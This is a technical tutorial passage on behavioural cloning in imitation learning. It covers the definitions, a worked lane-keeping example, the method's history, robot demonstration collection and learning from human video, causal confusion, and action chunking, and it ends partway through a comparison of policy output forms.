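# Behavioural cloning: learning to act by regression on expert demonstrations

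## What behavioural cloning is and what it leaves out

Behavioural cloning is a way of programming a machine by example. An expert does a task repeatedly while a computer records each situation and the expert's response to it. A standard supervised-learning method then fits a function that takes the situation as input and gives the response as output, and this function controls the machine. Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning, the family of methods that derive behaviour from demonstrations. Engineers have used it for simulated cranes, cars, robot arms and video games, and (usually under another name) for language models.

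Behavioural cloning learns only what the expert did in each situation. Unlike related methods, it doesn't infer what the expert was trying to achieve.

### States, actions and policies

The *state* of a car on a road is everything about the system that affects what happens next, including the car's position, heading, speed and perhaps how wet the road is. If we divide time into short steps and the description of the state is complete, the next state depends only on the present state and what the driver does now. Textbooks call this the Markov property.

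The learner seldom gets the whole state. It gets an *observation*, such as a camera image, which may not show a cyclist behind a lorry. The *context* is whatever stays fixed for one run of the task, such as the car's destination or, for a robot that hits a ball, the ball's position. An *action* is the command issued at one time step, here a turn of the wheel. Control engineers call this a "control input", and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a long survey focused mostly on robotics, uses the two terms interchangeably.

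A *trajectory*, written τ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …), is the sequence of states x and actions u in one run. The *horizon*, H, is the number of time steps in the run. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the expert produced. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state and context. A *rollout* is a run in which the learned policy, rather than the expert, picks the actions.

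The last term is the *reward function*, which scores states and actions. The middle of the lane scores high and the ditch scores low. In this framework, good behaviour earns a high total score over a run. Behavioural cloning doesn't use a reward function, but competing methods do.

### Two forms of the problem, one recipe

A cloned policy can produce its output one step at a time or all at once. The step-by-step form is

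uₜ = π(xₜ, s),

where xₜ is the state at step t and s is the context. A network that turns each camera frame into a steering angle works like this. The all-at-once form is

τ = π(s).

In this form, the robot observes the situation once and the policy returns the complete motion. Osa and colleagues give the example of a robot that ties knots. A human expert demonstrates the task in various situations, and regression is then used to map the situation to a trajectory. This form needs a lower-level controller to make the motors follow the planned path, but commercial robot arms often come with one.

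The choice also changes what counts as a data point. Ten demonstrations of a hundred steps each yield a thousand state–action pairs if the policy predicts one action at a time, but only ten context–trajectory pairs if it predicts whole trajectories.

Either way the learning problem is regression, and Osa and colleagues boil it down to four steps:

1. Collect a dataset of expert demonstrations.
2. Choose a policy representation, meaning a family of functions π(·; θ) with adjustable parameters θ. It might be a straight line, a decision tree or a large neural network.
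3. Choose an objective that measures how far the policy's outputs lie from the expert's.
4. Adjust θ on the dataset to optimise that objective, and return the resulting policy.

For N recorded state–action pairs and a loss ℓ, steps 3 and 4 amount to finding the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(xᵢ, sᵢ; θ), uᵢ).

This formula does not include the next state. Shuffling the pairs does not change the result, because the sum does not depend on how the action at step 3 led to the state at step 4. This makes the policy easy to fit, since fitting requires no simulator, no robot in the loop and no model of how the car moves. But a low sum shows only that the policy matches the expert closely on states the expert visited. In a rollout, small errors can compound as they carry the machine to states the expert never saw.

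### A worked example: keeping to the lane

Suppose a car sits x metres to the right of the lane's centre (negative x means to the left), and the action u shifts it sideways by u metres in one step. Its next offset is then

x′ = x + u.

The expert steers by the rule u = −0.5x, which halves the offset x at every step. The learner sees only three records of the expert's steering, written as pairs (x, u): (1, −0.5), (2, −1.1) and (−1, 0.4). The first pair fits the rule exactly, but the other two are off by a tenth of a metre because the expert's hand is not perfectly steady.

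Those three pairs are step 1. For step 2, take the simplest representation that could work, u = kx, with a single parameter k, the gain. For step 3, take the squared error:

L(k) = (−0.5 − k)² + (−1.1 − 2k)² + (0.4 + k)².

Step 4 is a line of calculus. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ², so

k = (−0.5 − 2.2 − 0.4) / (1 + 4 + 1) = −3.1/6 ≈ −0.517.

Both policies now drive from x = 2. At each step, the expert multiplies the offset by 0.5 and the clone multiplies it by about 0.483.

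| Step | Expert's offset | Clone's offset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.967 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

The clone steers slightly too hard but stays within about three centimetres of the expert's path. This is a success, though two details in the numbers are worth examining more closely.

The clone's training error, the sum of its squared errors on the three records, is 0.0183. This is lower than the 0.02 for the expert's own rule, k = −0.5, because the clone has fitted a little of the expert's unsteadiness. But fitting one line through several slips also partly cancels them, so on two of the three records the clone is closer to the expert's rule than the expert was. At x = −1, for example, the rule gives 0.5, the expert gave 0.4, and the clone gives 0.517.

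This example also tolerates a much worse fit, because any gain between −2 and 0 eventually brings the car back to the centre. That range follows from x′ = x + u, an equation used to run the policies but not to fit them.

### What the other methods need

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, somebody supplies a reward function, and the algorithm searches, usually by repeated trial, for the policy with the largest expected total reward, J(π) = E[Σ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes reinforcement learning, where the expert scores the machine's attempts, from imitation learning, where the expert shows how to do the task.

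Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with demonstrations. It assumes that the expert acted nearly optimally under some unknown reward function, tries to recover that function, and then looks for a policy that does well under it.

| Method | Reward function | Demonstrations | Trial runs or a model of the dynamics | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | given | not required | required | a policy |
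| Inverse reinforcement learning | inferred | required | usually required | a reward function, and a policy derived from it |
| Behavioural cloning | none | required | not required in the basic recipe | a policy |

In the lane example, suppose the reward at each step is −(x² + 2u²), which penalises being off-centre and making large sideways movements. Over an infinite run, the best policy is exactly u = −0.5x. (To check this, suppose the total future penalty from offset x is 2x². The best u then minimises x² + 2u² + 2(x + u)², which gives u = −x/2, and substituting this back gives a total of 2x², as supposed.) A reinforcement learner with this reward and either enough trials or the equation of motion arrives at the expert's gain without seeing any of the expert's demonstrations.

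An inverse reinforcement learner would use the three noisy records and an assumption about the reward, for example that it has the form −(x² + ru²) with r unknown. The true value of r is 2, but the value that best fits the records is about 1.81. The best policy for the reward with this fitted value has a gain of −0.517.

The two imitators drive identically here, but inverse reinforcement learning took more work. It needed the equation x′ = x + u and had to solve a control problem to find the gain for each candidate r. In return, it recovered r = 1.81, the weight the expert gives to avoiding sharp movements relative to staying centred. If the car had different steering, this value would still be usable but the gain of −0.517 would not, because the gain depends on the old steering. Osa and colleagues note that a cloned policy holds for as long as the learned mapping does, while a policy from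 inverse reinforcement learning holds for as long as the recovered reward does. They advise choosing whichever describes the behaviour more compactly.

The designers of one four-legged robot recovered a reward for footstep planning as a function of terrain features, which let the planner cope with different terrain. Doing the same for knot-tying would be hard because complex manipulation often calls for a nonlinear reward. In such a task, the direct mapping from states to actions may be the only thing anyone knows how to learn.

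### Origins and the name

Behavioural cloning was in use about 25 years before it got its name. In 1964 Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith published *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems*, which Osa and colleagues list as cloning by linear regression. Widrow used the Adaline, a single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. He explained in an abstract from the same period that once the state of a control system is written as a pattern, learning to control it is the same problem as learning to classify patterns. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College describe what is apparently the first of these systems. Its expert was a working automatic controller, and an Adaline learned from the controller's inputs and outputs to produce the right force on a cart.

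A human took over the role five years later. *Man-Machine Co-operation on a Learning Task* (Chambers and Michie, 1969) described work at Edinburgh on systems in which person and computer each contribute what the other finds hard. The task was to keep a pole upright on a moving cart by pushing left or right. Their program, BOXES, divided the possible states into compartments, recorded the human's decisions in each one, and then always applied the decision the human had made most often there. In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie later quoted their answer to the objection that such a machine could never beat its trainer. The human is inconsistent even within one situation, and a single slip can drop the pole, but always applying the majority decision avoids these slips. The same effect appeared at x = −1 in the lane example. The best-known early system followed in 1988,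 when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a neural network with one hidden layer, to steer a vehicle from camera images, and warned that demonstrations of accurate driving alone would not be enough.

The name came from work on a different problem, which is that people cannot explain many of their skills. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, calls these skills "sub-cognitive" because people perform them without thinking. Some crane operators, for instance, move loads faster than any automatic controller but cannot state the rules they follow, so an engineer asks them to demonstrate instead. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* (roughly, "behavioural cloning by machine-learning methods"), credit Donald Michie with proposing and naming the method, citing his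 publications of 1990 and 1993. Surveys more often cite Bain and Sammut (2001), *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, which began circulating in the mid-1990s. Sources also disagree slightly about which work came first. Sammut names a 1990 pole-balancing study by Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, while Michie himself dated the first example to 1969. The earlier date seems fair, since the 1969 program fits all four steps.

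### Clones without goals

An early project by the same group of researchers showed the problems caused by leaving out the goal. Bain and Sammut describe the project, in which three people each flew a set course 30 times in a flight simulator, producing a log of about 90,000 control events. A decision-tree program turned the logs into rules. One take-off rule was, in effect, to hold the pitch level if the nose was up by more than 4 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise to pull the stick back hard if the plane was moving. The resulting autopilots flew more smoothly than the humans had, because pruning the trees removed many of the pilots' stray corrections.

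But the take-off rule does not include the pilot's goal, which was to climb to 2,000 feet. The programmers supplied the goals by hand. They divided the course into seven stages before the learning began, trained separate rules for each, and wrote the code that decided when to move to the next stage. Behavioural cloning produced only the rules for working the controls within each stage.

Michie recounts a case in which the learner was not given the goal. In a version of the pole-and-cart task, most of the score came from how often the player got the cart across the middle of the track. A decision tree trained on many of an expert's runs kept the cart near the middle, as the expert did, and balanced the pole more steadily. But the expert's wobbles and corrections had been carrying the cart back and forth across the middle. The clone had averaged them away, so it hardly crossed the middle and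 scored badly. It was an excellent copy by the measure it was trained on, but nothing in the data or the loss marked the crossings as the goal.

Urbančič and Bratko report that in the harder domains, flying and crane control, a clone could have serious trouble if it started from a slightly different state. They suggest two reasons for this. The examples cover the range of situations thinly, and the clones merely react, with no representation of the operator's goals or of what causes what. They thought the second reason mattered more. Bain and Sammut took a similar view and set out to learn goals separately from the actions that achieve them, which is a step away from pure cloning.

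### Where the recipe is in use in 2026

Very large neural networks have mostly replaced decision trees, but the four steps have not changed. In robotics, the current form is the vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents these models as part of a shift towards "end-to-end" design, where one learned mapping from sensor input to action replaces separate modules for perception, planning and control. When engineers train such a model on recordings of people operating the robot, they are using behavioural cloning, with the instruction as the context. Developers of self-driving cars do something similar with logs of human driving, often as one component of a larger system.

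In games, cloning is often a first stage. According to Osa and colleagues, AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, began with a network fitted to 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, then improved by playing against itself. In other games, cloning has been the whole method. The shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive has no programming interface that would let an agent practise faster than real time, so Tim Pearce and Jun Zhu trained an agent on recorded human play. It worked from the pixels on the screen and reached an intermediate level of skill, according to the news item *behavioral cloning shootout*.

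The largest use of behavioural cloning by far is called supervised fine-tuning. A developer who wants a language model to answer questions collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the network to reproduce the answers. The prompt is the context s, the state x is the text of the answer so far, and the action u is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy is the network's probability distribution over possible next tokens, and the usual loss is −log π(u | x, s), summed over the tokens of the demonstrated answer. The dynamics are about as simple as the car's, since the next state is the old text with u added at the end.

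## Recording demonstrations and choosing what the policy sees

Behavioural cloning needs demonstrations that record both states and actions. With a language model, the recording contains every action, because the actions are the tokens of the written answer. Physical tasks are harder to record. A video of someone pouring a drink shows where the bottle went, but not which motor commands would make a robot move it the same way. Even with complete state–action pairs, an engineer has to decide which situations the demonstrations should cover and which parts of the recording the policy gets as input. A bad choice of either can make the policy fail even when its prediction error is very low.

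### Which recordings contain actions

In *teleoperation*, the expert drives the robot from a distance with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a spacemouse, which is a knob that responds to pushes and twists in any direction. A computer sends each command to the motors and stores it. Some laboratories use a pair of arms instead. The expert moves one by hand, the other follows, and the positions of the leading arm serve as the commands. Logs of normal use can also contain actions. For example, a car's computer can save the steering angle and pedal positions along with the camera frames.

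In *kinesthetic teaching*, the expert guides the robot's arm through the task by hand while the motors only cancel the arm's weight. The arm's sensors record where it went, but nobody issued a command, so the recording has states and no actions. To get the actions, engineers put the objects back and make the robot retrace the path. At each step, the action is the recorded pose minus the robot's current pose. The cameras film the scene again during the replay, without the expert's hand in the way.

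This fails when the arm has to press on something. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) had a demonstrator guide an arm to press the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser. The recording captured the arm's position but not the force it applied, so the first replay failed. A second replay, corrected for the first one's errors, pushed the pump down, but its actions were jerky, and the policy trained on them did worse than the policies trained on teleoperated data.

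One person, equally practised in all three methods, recorded 100 demonstrations per task by hand-guiding, virtual-reality controller and spacemouse. For opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down, which needed no force, hand-guided data produced better policies than data from either of the other methods. The demonstrator acted more consistently in similar states when hand-guiding. Teleoperated demonstrations varied more and so covered more states, which is also useful, and mixing the two kinds of data gave better policies still. The evidence for mixing is weaker than it looks, because on the glass task the mixture scored 75% and pure hand-guiding 70%, a difference of one trial out of 20.

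*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) also found that hand-guiding was generally the easiest and most efficient method. But most of the 12 people in Li and colleagues' user study would choose teleoperation for a large dataset, because moving a robot arm by hand is physically tiring.

| Recording | What it contains | Robot actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation, paired arms | commands and observations | yes |
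| Hand-guiding | the arm's poses | only after a replay |
| Hand-held gripper with a camera | the gripper's path and view | yes, as gripper movements |
| Logs of driving or play | observations, usually with the controls | usually |
| Motion capture of a person | positions of hands or limbs | no |
| Ordinary video | images | no |

### Cloning when the actions are missing

One way to fill in a missing action is to infer it from its effect. An ordinary dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. An *inverse dynamics model* takes two successive states, s and s′, and predicts the action that probably led from one to the other, P(a | s, s′).

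The car from the lane example now has weak steering, so a command u shifts it by only 0.8u metres. The learner doesn't know this figure, so it first issues random commands and records the results. A command of 1 moves the car 0.8 metres, a command of −0.5 moves it −0.4 metres, and the rule u = (x′ − x)/0.8 fits all the results. The learner then receives a recording of an expert whose offset went from 2 to 1 to 0.5, without the actions. The rule gives the missing actions as −1.25 and −0.625, and regression on the pairs (2, −1.25) and (1, −0.625) gives a gain of −0.625. The expert used a gain of −0.5 in a car with normal steering, but this car needs −0.625 to follow the same path.

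Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, turned the idea into a general algorithm:

1. Let the machine act at random, and store each state, action and next state.
2. Fit an inverse dynamics model to these records by maximum likelihood. Use only the part of the state that describes the machine itself (the joints of an arm but not the position of its target), so that the same model can serve for other tasks.
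3. Run the model over each pair of successive states in the demonstrations and take the most probable action.
4. Clone as usual, with the inferred actions as labels.

If the machine can practise further, it runs the cloned policy, adds the new experience to its records and repeats the last three steps. This helps because random movement seldom resembles what an expert does, so the first inverse model has little data on the transitions that matter most.

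Torabi and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. With 1,000 random steps, it balanced a pole as well as the expert. With 500,000 steps, it trained a four-legged "ant" to run almost as well as one trained by GAIL, a method that adjusts a policy by trial until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Although GAIL was given the expert's actions, it needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach the same performance. The new method did worse than competing methods on a task with an underpowered car on a hill.

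These were good results for 2018, but the learner had the advantages of exact states from the simulator and the same body as the demonstrator. Some actions also can't be inferred from states, as in the sanitiser problem. An arm pressing on a table is still whether it presses gently or hard, so the states don't show the difference.

*Pixels to Play* (2025) describes a Minecraft project whose developers fitted an inverse dynamics model to a labelled set of recordings, then used it to label the internet videos that made up most of the training data. Every Minecraft player uses the same controls, so a model fitted to one group of players carries over to another, whereas the bodies of people and robots differ much more.

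### Learning from video of people

Early work mostly avoided the difference between hands and grippers by using human video only to train the vision part of a policy. One such system, R3M, raised manipulation success by more than 20% over training from scratch, according to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026). Research in 2025 and 2026 has also tried to extract actions from the video.

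The most direct approach treats a person as one more kind of robot. *EgoDex* (2025) provides first-person video for this, recorded with a headset that also tracks every finger joint. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tracked the hands of people wearing head cameras and used the movement of the palm and two fingers as the movement of a gripper. They used only robot data to teach the model when to open and close the gripper, because it is hard to judge from video how far a hand is open. They then trained an existing robot model, π0.5, on equal parts human and robot recordings, with three to five hours of human data per task.

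The human recordings contained information that the robot data lacked, and adding them raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying a dresser from 25% to 50%. In another task, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human data showed people sorting them by colour. Adding the human data raised sorting accuracy from 57%, which was close to random placement, to 78%.

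But this worked only for a model that had already trained on a large and varied robot dataset. When Kareer and colleagues started from a model with little or no robot training, the human recordings didn't help. As the robot data became more varied, the network's internal representations of human and robot scenes began to overlap, and the human recordings began to help.

*EgoVLA* (2025) starts from human video instead, but its model still needs fine-tuning on a moderate number of robot demonstrations before it can control a robot. *HumanEgo* (2026) needs no robot demonstrations. Its software removes the human arm from the images and describes hand and gripper in the same coordinates. With minutes of video, it reached 92.5% success across four tasks, 41 percentage points higher than policies trained on the same amount of teleoperation time. The method requires special glasses to track the hands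 and assumes that objects don't slip once grasped, and its precision stops improving at about a centimetre.

Other projects do not use hand tracking. *EXE* (2026) learns "latent actions", codes that summarise how one video frame turns into the next. An inverse dynamics model trained without real actions produces these codes, so a later step must translate them into motor commands. *EXE* tries to separate the part of each code that hands and grippers share, such as reaching and grasping, from the part specific to human hands. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains on human video without action labels by predicting what the scene will look like next. On a real two-armed robot it did about as well as π0.5 while using less robot data, though both rarely managed to hang up a cup, uncap a bottle or load a toaster.

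More human video seems to help. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) held the robot data fixed and increased the human data in four steps from zero to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours and found that the error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours, and that this error predicted the robot's performance well. Its training still includes a small stage of matched human and robot data to relate human movements to the robot's.

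### Why flawless driving is poor training data

A recording can have a correct action for every state and still be nearly useless. Suppose the driver in the lane example is perfect and never leaves the centre. Every record is the pair (0, 0), so the formula for the best gain, Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ², gives 0/0. Every gain fits the data with zero error, including k = 1, which doubles any offset at every step and puts the car in the ditch. To learn how to return to the centre, the learner needs examples that start away from it.

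Pomerleau met this problem with ALVINN, his steering network. The method he published in 1991 altered the camera images. For each frame, software shifted and rotated the picture to make 14 more, each showing the road as it would look if the vehicle were off-centre or pointing the wrong way. A geometric formula then calculated how the driver's steering would have to change to bring the vehicle back to the middle of the road a set distance ahead. Drivers could instead have swerved on purpose, with learning switched off during the swerve and on again for the recovery, but this would have taken many swerves and been dangerous in traffic.

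Each frame produced 15 training examples, only one of which the human had demonstrated. ALVINN also kept a store of 200 recent examples so that a long straight stretch wouldn't wipe out what it had learned about bends. The recoveries are only as good as the formula used to compute them. The geometry is simple for a vehicle on a fairly flat road, but nobody has a similar formula for a glass slipping out of a gripper.

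*Noise injection* makes the expert demonstrate recoveries. While the expert demonstrates, the computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the machine carries it out. The machine drifts, the expert corrects it, and the computer records the expert's command without the disturbance. If the expert in the lane example steers by u = −0.5x and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the car's offsets end up with a standard deviation of about 0.35 metres, and the recording pairs each offset with the expert's correction.

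The noise has to be the right size. Too little leaves the recording as narrow as before, and too much makes the task impossible to demonstrate. *DART* (2017) proposes an algorithm that matches the noise to the mistakes the learner is likely to make. As *Learning Robust Bed Making using Deep Imitation Learning with DART* (2017) explains, the engineers first train a policy π on a small dataset and compare it with held-out demonstrations. For a single action with Gaussian noise, the best-fitting variance is the average squared disagreement,

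σ² = (1/n) Σᵢ (π(xᵢ) − uᵢ)².

They can then collect more data with this noise, retrain and estimate σ again. On simulated tasks, *DART* matched methods that call on the expert during the learner's own runs, and on a real robot it did significantly better than ordinary cloning. The expert also stays in control throughout, so they don't have to deal with a half-trained robot in hopeless positions.

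### More demonstrations or more places

Noise widens the coverage around one path, but a robot that has to work in other people's kitchens also needs to cope with tables, lighting and mugs it hasn't seen. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) investigates whether it is better to use recording time for more demonstrations or for more variety, drawing on over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots.

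People used a hand-held gripper to record demonstrations of two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For the main experiment, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. The researchers then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these environment–object pairs, using between a small fraction and all of the demonstrations. They tested each policy in eight new environments with new objects. A person scored each stage of the task, and the researchers ran the different policies in random order to reduce the effect of the scorer's expectations.

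The shortfall from a perfect score, Y, followed a power law, Y = βX^α, where X is the number of pairs and α is negative. Extra demonstrations in the same places did not follow a power law; they helped quickly at first and then hardly at all. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, improvement stopped at about 400, 800 and 1,600 total demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. When the researchers had many environments, recording several objects in each one brought no noticeable improvement.

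Based on this, they recommended collecting data in 32 environments, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per object, and tested this approach on two new tasks. Four people collected the data in an afternoon. The policies succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% of the time at unplugging chargers, in environments and with objects that were not in the training data.

The recipe is better supported than the power laws. Each law is a line fitted to only six points. Extrapolating the one for the mouse task gives 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99, which is about 37 times as many as anyone collected, and nobody has tested that prediction. The four tasks are also short and fairly easy, and harder ones may need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

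More data of the same kind can even make a policy worse. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The 10-hour policies did best in most of their tests, including those in dense traffic and unfamiliar towns. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so the extra hours added many more examples of these and few of anything else. As the data grew, a larger share of the failures happened because the car stopped and never set off again.

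### When an extra input makes the policy worse

The trouble came from the speed input. Codevilla and colleagues gave the policy a camera image, a route command such as "take the next right", and the car's speed, which it needs because a single image does not show how fast the car is going. In the recordings, a car with a speed of zero is usually waiting at a red light and is still waiting a moment later, so zero speed is an excellent predictor of no throttle. Once the trained policy had stopped the car for any reason, it read zero speed and applied no throttle, so the car stayed still. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

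de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the general account. Their illustration is a pair of driving policies. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well. The first one, however, has learned to brake when the brake light is on, since in the recordings the light and the braking almost always go together. On the road nobody else is braking, the light stays off, and the car doesn't stop for the pedestrian. The policy has mistaken an effect of braking for its cause, and an extra input has made it worse. *Causal confusion* is the name for this kind of mistake.

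The lane example shows why a large dataset does not prevent this problem. In the expert's ideal runs, the offset halves at every step, so the action does too: −1, −0.5, −0.25. If the policy also receives the previous action, v, as an input, two rules fit perfectly from the second step of each run onwards, u = −0.5x and u = 0.5v. More recordings of the same kind cannot distinguish them. But if the car starts two metres from the centre with a previous action of zero, the first rule steers it back, while the second outputs zero at every step and never corrects the offset.

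De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Pong. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action in the corner of the screen. For comparison, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations without the previous action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when the policies performed the tasks themselves, those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the lower prediction error scored lower.

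They also highlight results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent path. In the table, lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's held-out actions.

| Policy | Perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
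| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Noise injection should help here in principle, because a random push changes the car's offset, the expert's next action responds to that offset, and the rule u = 0.5v no longer fits. But Wang and colleagues disturbed their expert during recording, and giving the policy history still did harm, so noise alone doesn't seem to be enough.

The simplest remedy is to remove the misleading input, if the policy can do without it. Most robot policies receive camera images along with *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joint or hand positions. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies with these readings memorised the training paths. Removing the readings raised average success from 0% to 85% when the height of the setup changed and from 6% to 64% when positions shifted sideways. The policies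 without proprioception needed two wide-angle wrist cameras to show everything relevant to the task, and actions defined as movements relative to the current position. With a narrower view, removing the readings might well hurt performance.

Codevilla and colleagues could not remove speed from their network's inputs, so they also trained the network to predict speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual cues to speed, such as free road ahead. In a new town with new weather, the change raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic, success rose only from 54% to 56%, and some cars still got stuck.

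De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general method. They trained a single network while blanking out random subsets of its inputs and indicating which ones were blank, so the network contains a separate policy for every subset. They then ran some of these policies and used the total score from each run to estimate which inputs to keep. On the two simplest tasks, this found the true causes within tens of runs. However, the method needs a score, which behavioural cloning otherwise doesn't. They also tried asking an expert about selected states, but that didn't work in the Atari games. The method also needs each input to be a separate quantity, and performance dropped when the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs together. For camera images, another network first has to split the picture into such quantities.

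No general cure has been found since. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists newer cases, such as robot models that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. Each case has had its own fix, and none has been shown to work on another case. The only general remedy the paper lists is asking the expert for help while the learner acts, which is expensive.

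### When the expert knows more than the learner

In the cases so far, the learner had the information it needed but used the wrong part of it. A learner can also lack information that the expert had. A human driver may notice things that the camera misses, and a simulated expert often has access to the exact position of every object. Adding a history of observations and actions to the input may help the policy work out what the expert knew, but it can also make the policy perform worse.

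*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a small puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so in the recordings each box is chosen half the time and the prize is always inside. A learner that doesn't know where the prize is can only copy the frequencies and pick a box at random. If it then uses the same statistics to predict what is in the box it picked, it assigns probability one to the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

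The mistake is to treat the learner's own action as a clue. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what happens next. For someone watching the expert, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

The factor P(a | θ) belongs there because the expert chose a knowing θ. When the learner has chosen a without knowing θ, its choice carries no information and the factor should go:

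P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a) marks an action as an intervention from outside. Ordinary cloning on histories teaches the first formula because the expert produced every past action in the training data, but in a rollout the learner produces the past actions.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested what happens when the learner gets many attempts. Their game has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole run, and each pull brings a signal of right or wrong that is sometimes false. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is true 80% of the time. The learner starts by pulling a random lever, which is wrong, and receives the signal "wrong". This signal favours any particular other lever over the pulled one by 0.8 to 0.2, a factor of 4. But by the first formula,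 the pull itself favours the pulled lever by 0.9 to 0.025, a factor of 36, because an expert would hardly ever pull it if the other lever were correct. Despite the "wrong" signal, the odds on the pulled lever relative to the other therefore rise by a factor of 9.

The learner therefore pulls it again. In runs where this happened, the policy was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 attempts and was right only one time in five, the rate expected by chance. The second formula removes the factor of 36, so the learner soon tries another lever. Swamy and colleagues found that small changes in the two error rates could switch the first kind of learner between matching the expert and failing completely. That learner did better with a more careless expert, whose choices are weaker evidence.

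They saw the same pattern in a simulated running robot. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner observed only whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving an ordinary clone the last five time steps made it worse. The same history did not harm a policy trained with DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The histories in DAgger's data contain the learner's own mistakes, each followed by the right response, so the policy does not learn to rely on its past actions. Ortega and colleagues' proposal, "counterfactual teaching", also has the expert correct actions that the learner chose, so both methods need an expert available during training.

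In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) instead change the demonstrations, hiding some of the task information from the expert so that ordinary cloning can still work. An expert who can see exactly where a hole is puts the peg straight in, so a learner without that information can't learn from the recording how to find it. A "blindfolded" expert has to feel around for the hole, so the recording shows how to search.

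In experiments with video games and a real robot inserting pegs, clones of blindfolded experts did better on new tasks than clones of fully informed experts, and they needed fewer demonstrated tasks. In the accompanying theory, the error on new tasks scales with √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information the expert has and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. By that formula, cutting the expert's information to a quarter reduces the error as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

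## Predicting one action, a chunk of actions or a whole trajectory

After choosing the policy's inputs, engineers must decide how far ahead it should predict from each observation. If it predicts the next k actions, k = 1 gives the step-by-step form, k = H gives the all-at-once form, which covers the entire run, and values in between give an *action chunk*. Osa and colleagues also describe a more abstract output, a sequence of named skills such as "grasp" and "pour", each with its own lower-level policy.

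These approaches differ mainly in what happens when something goes wrong partway through. Suppose the car in the lane example starts two metres from the centre, and a gust of wind pushes it 0.4 metres to the right at the end of the first step. The table compares three policies that have all learned the expert's behaviour perfectly.

| Step | Looks at every step | Replays fixed actions | Fixed path, tracked by a controller |
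|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (after the gust) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

The first policy halves any offset it observes, so the effect of the gust fades. The second replays the actions that suited an undisturbed car, so the extra 0.4 metres remains. The third doesn't observe the gust either, but it outputs positions instead of actions, and a lower-level controller measures the car's position and steers it to the next point on the path.

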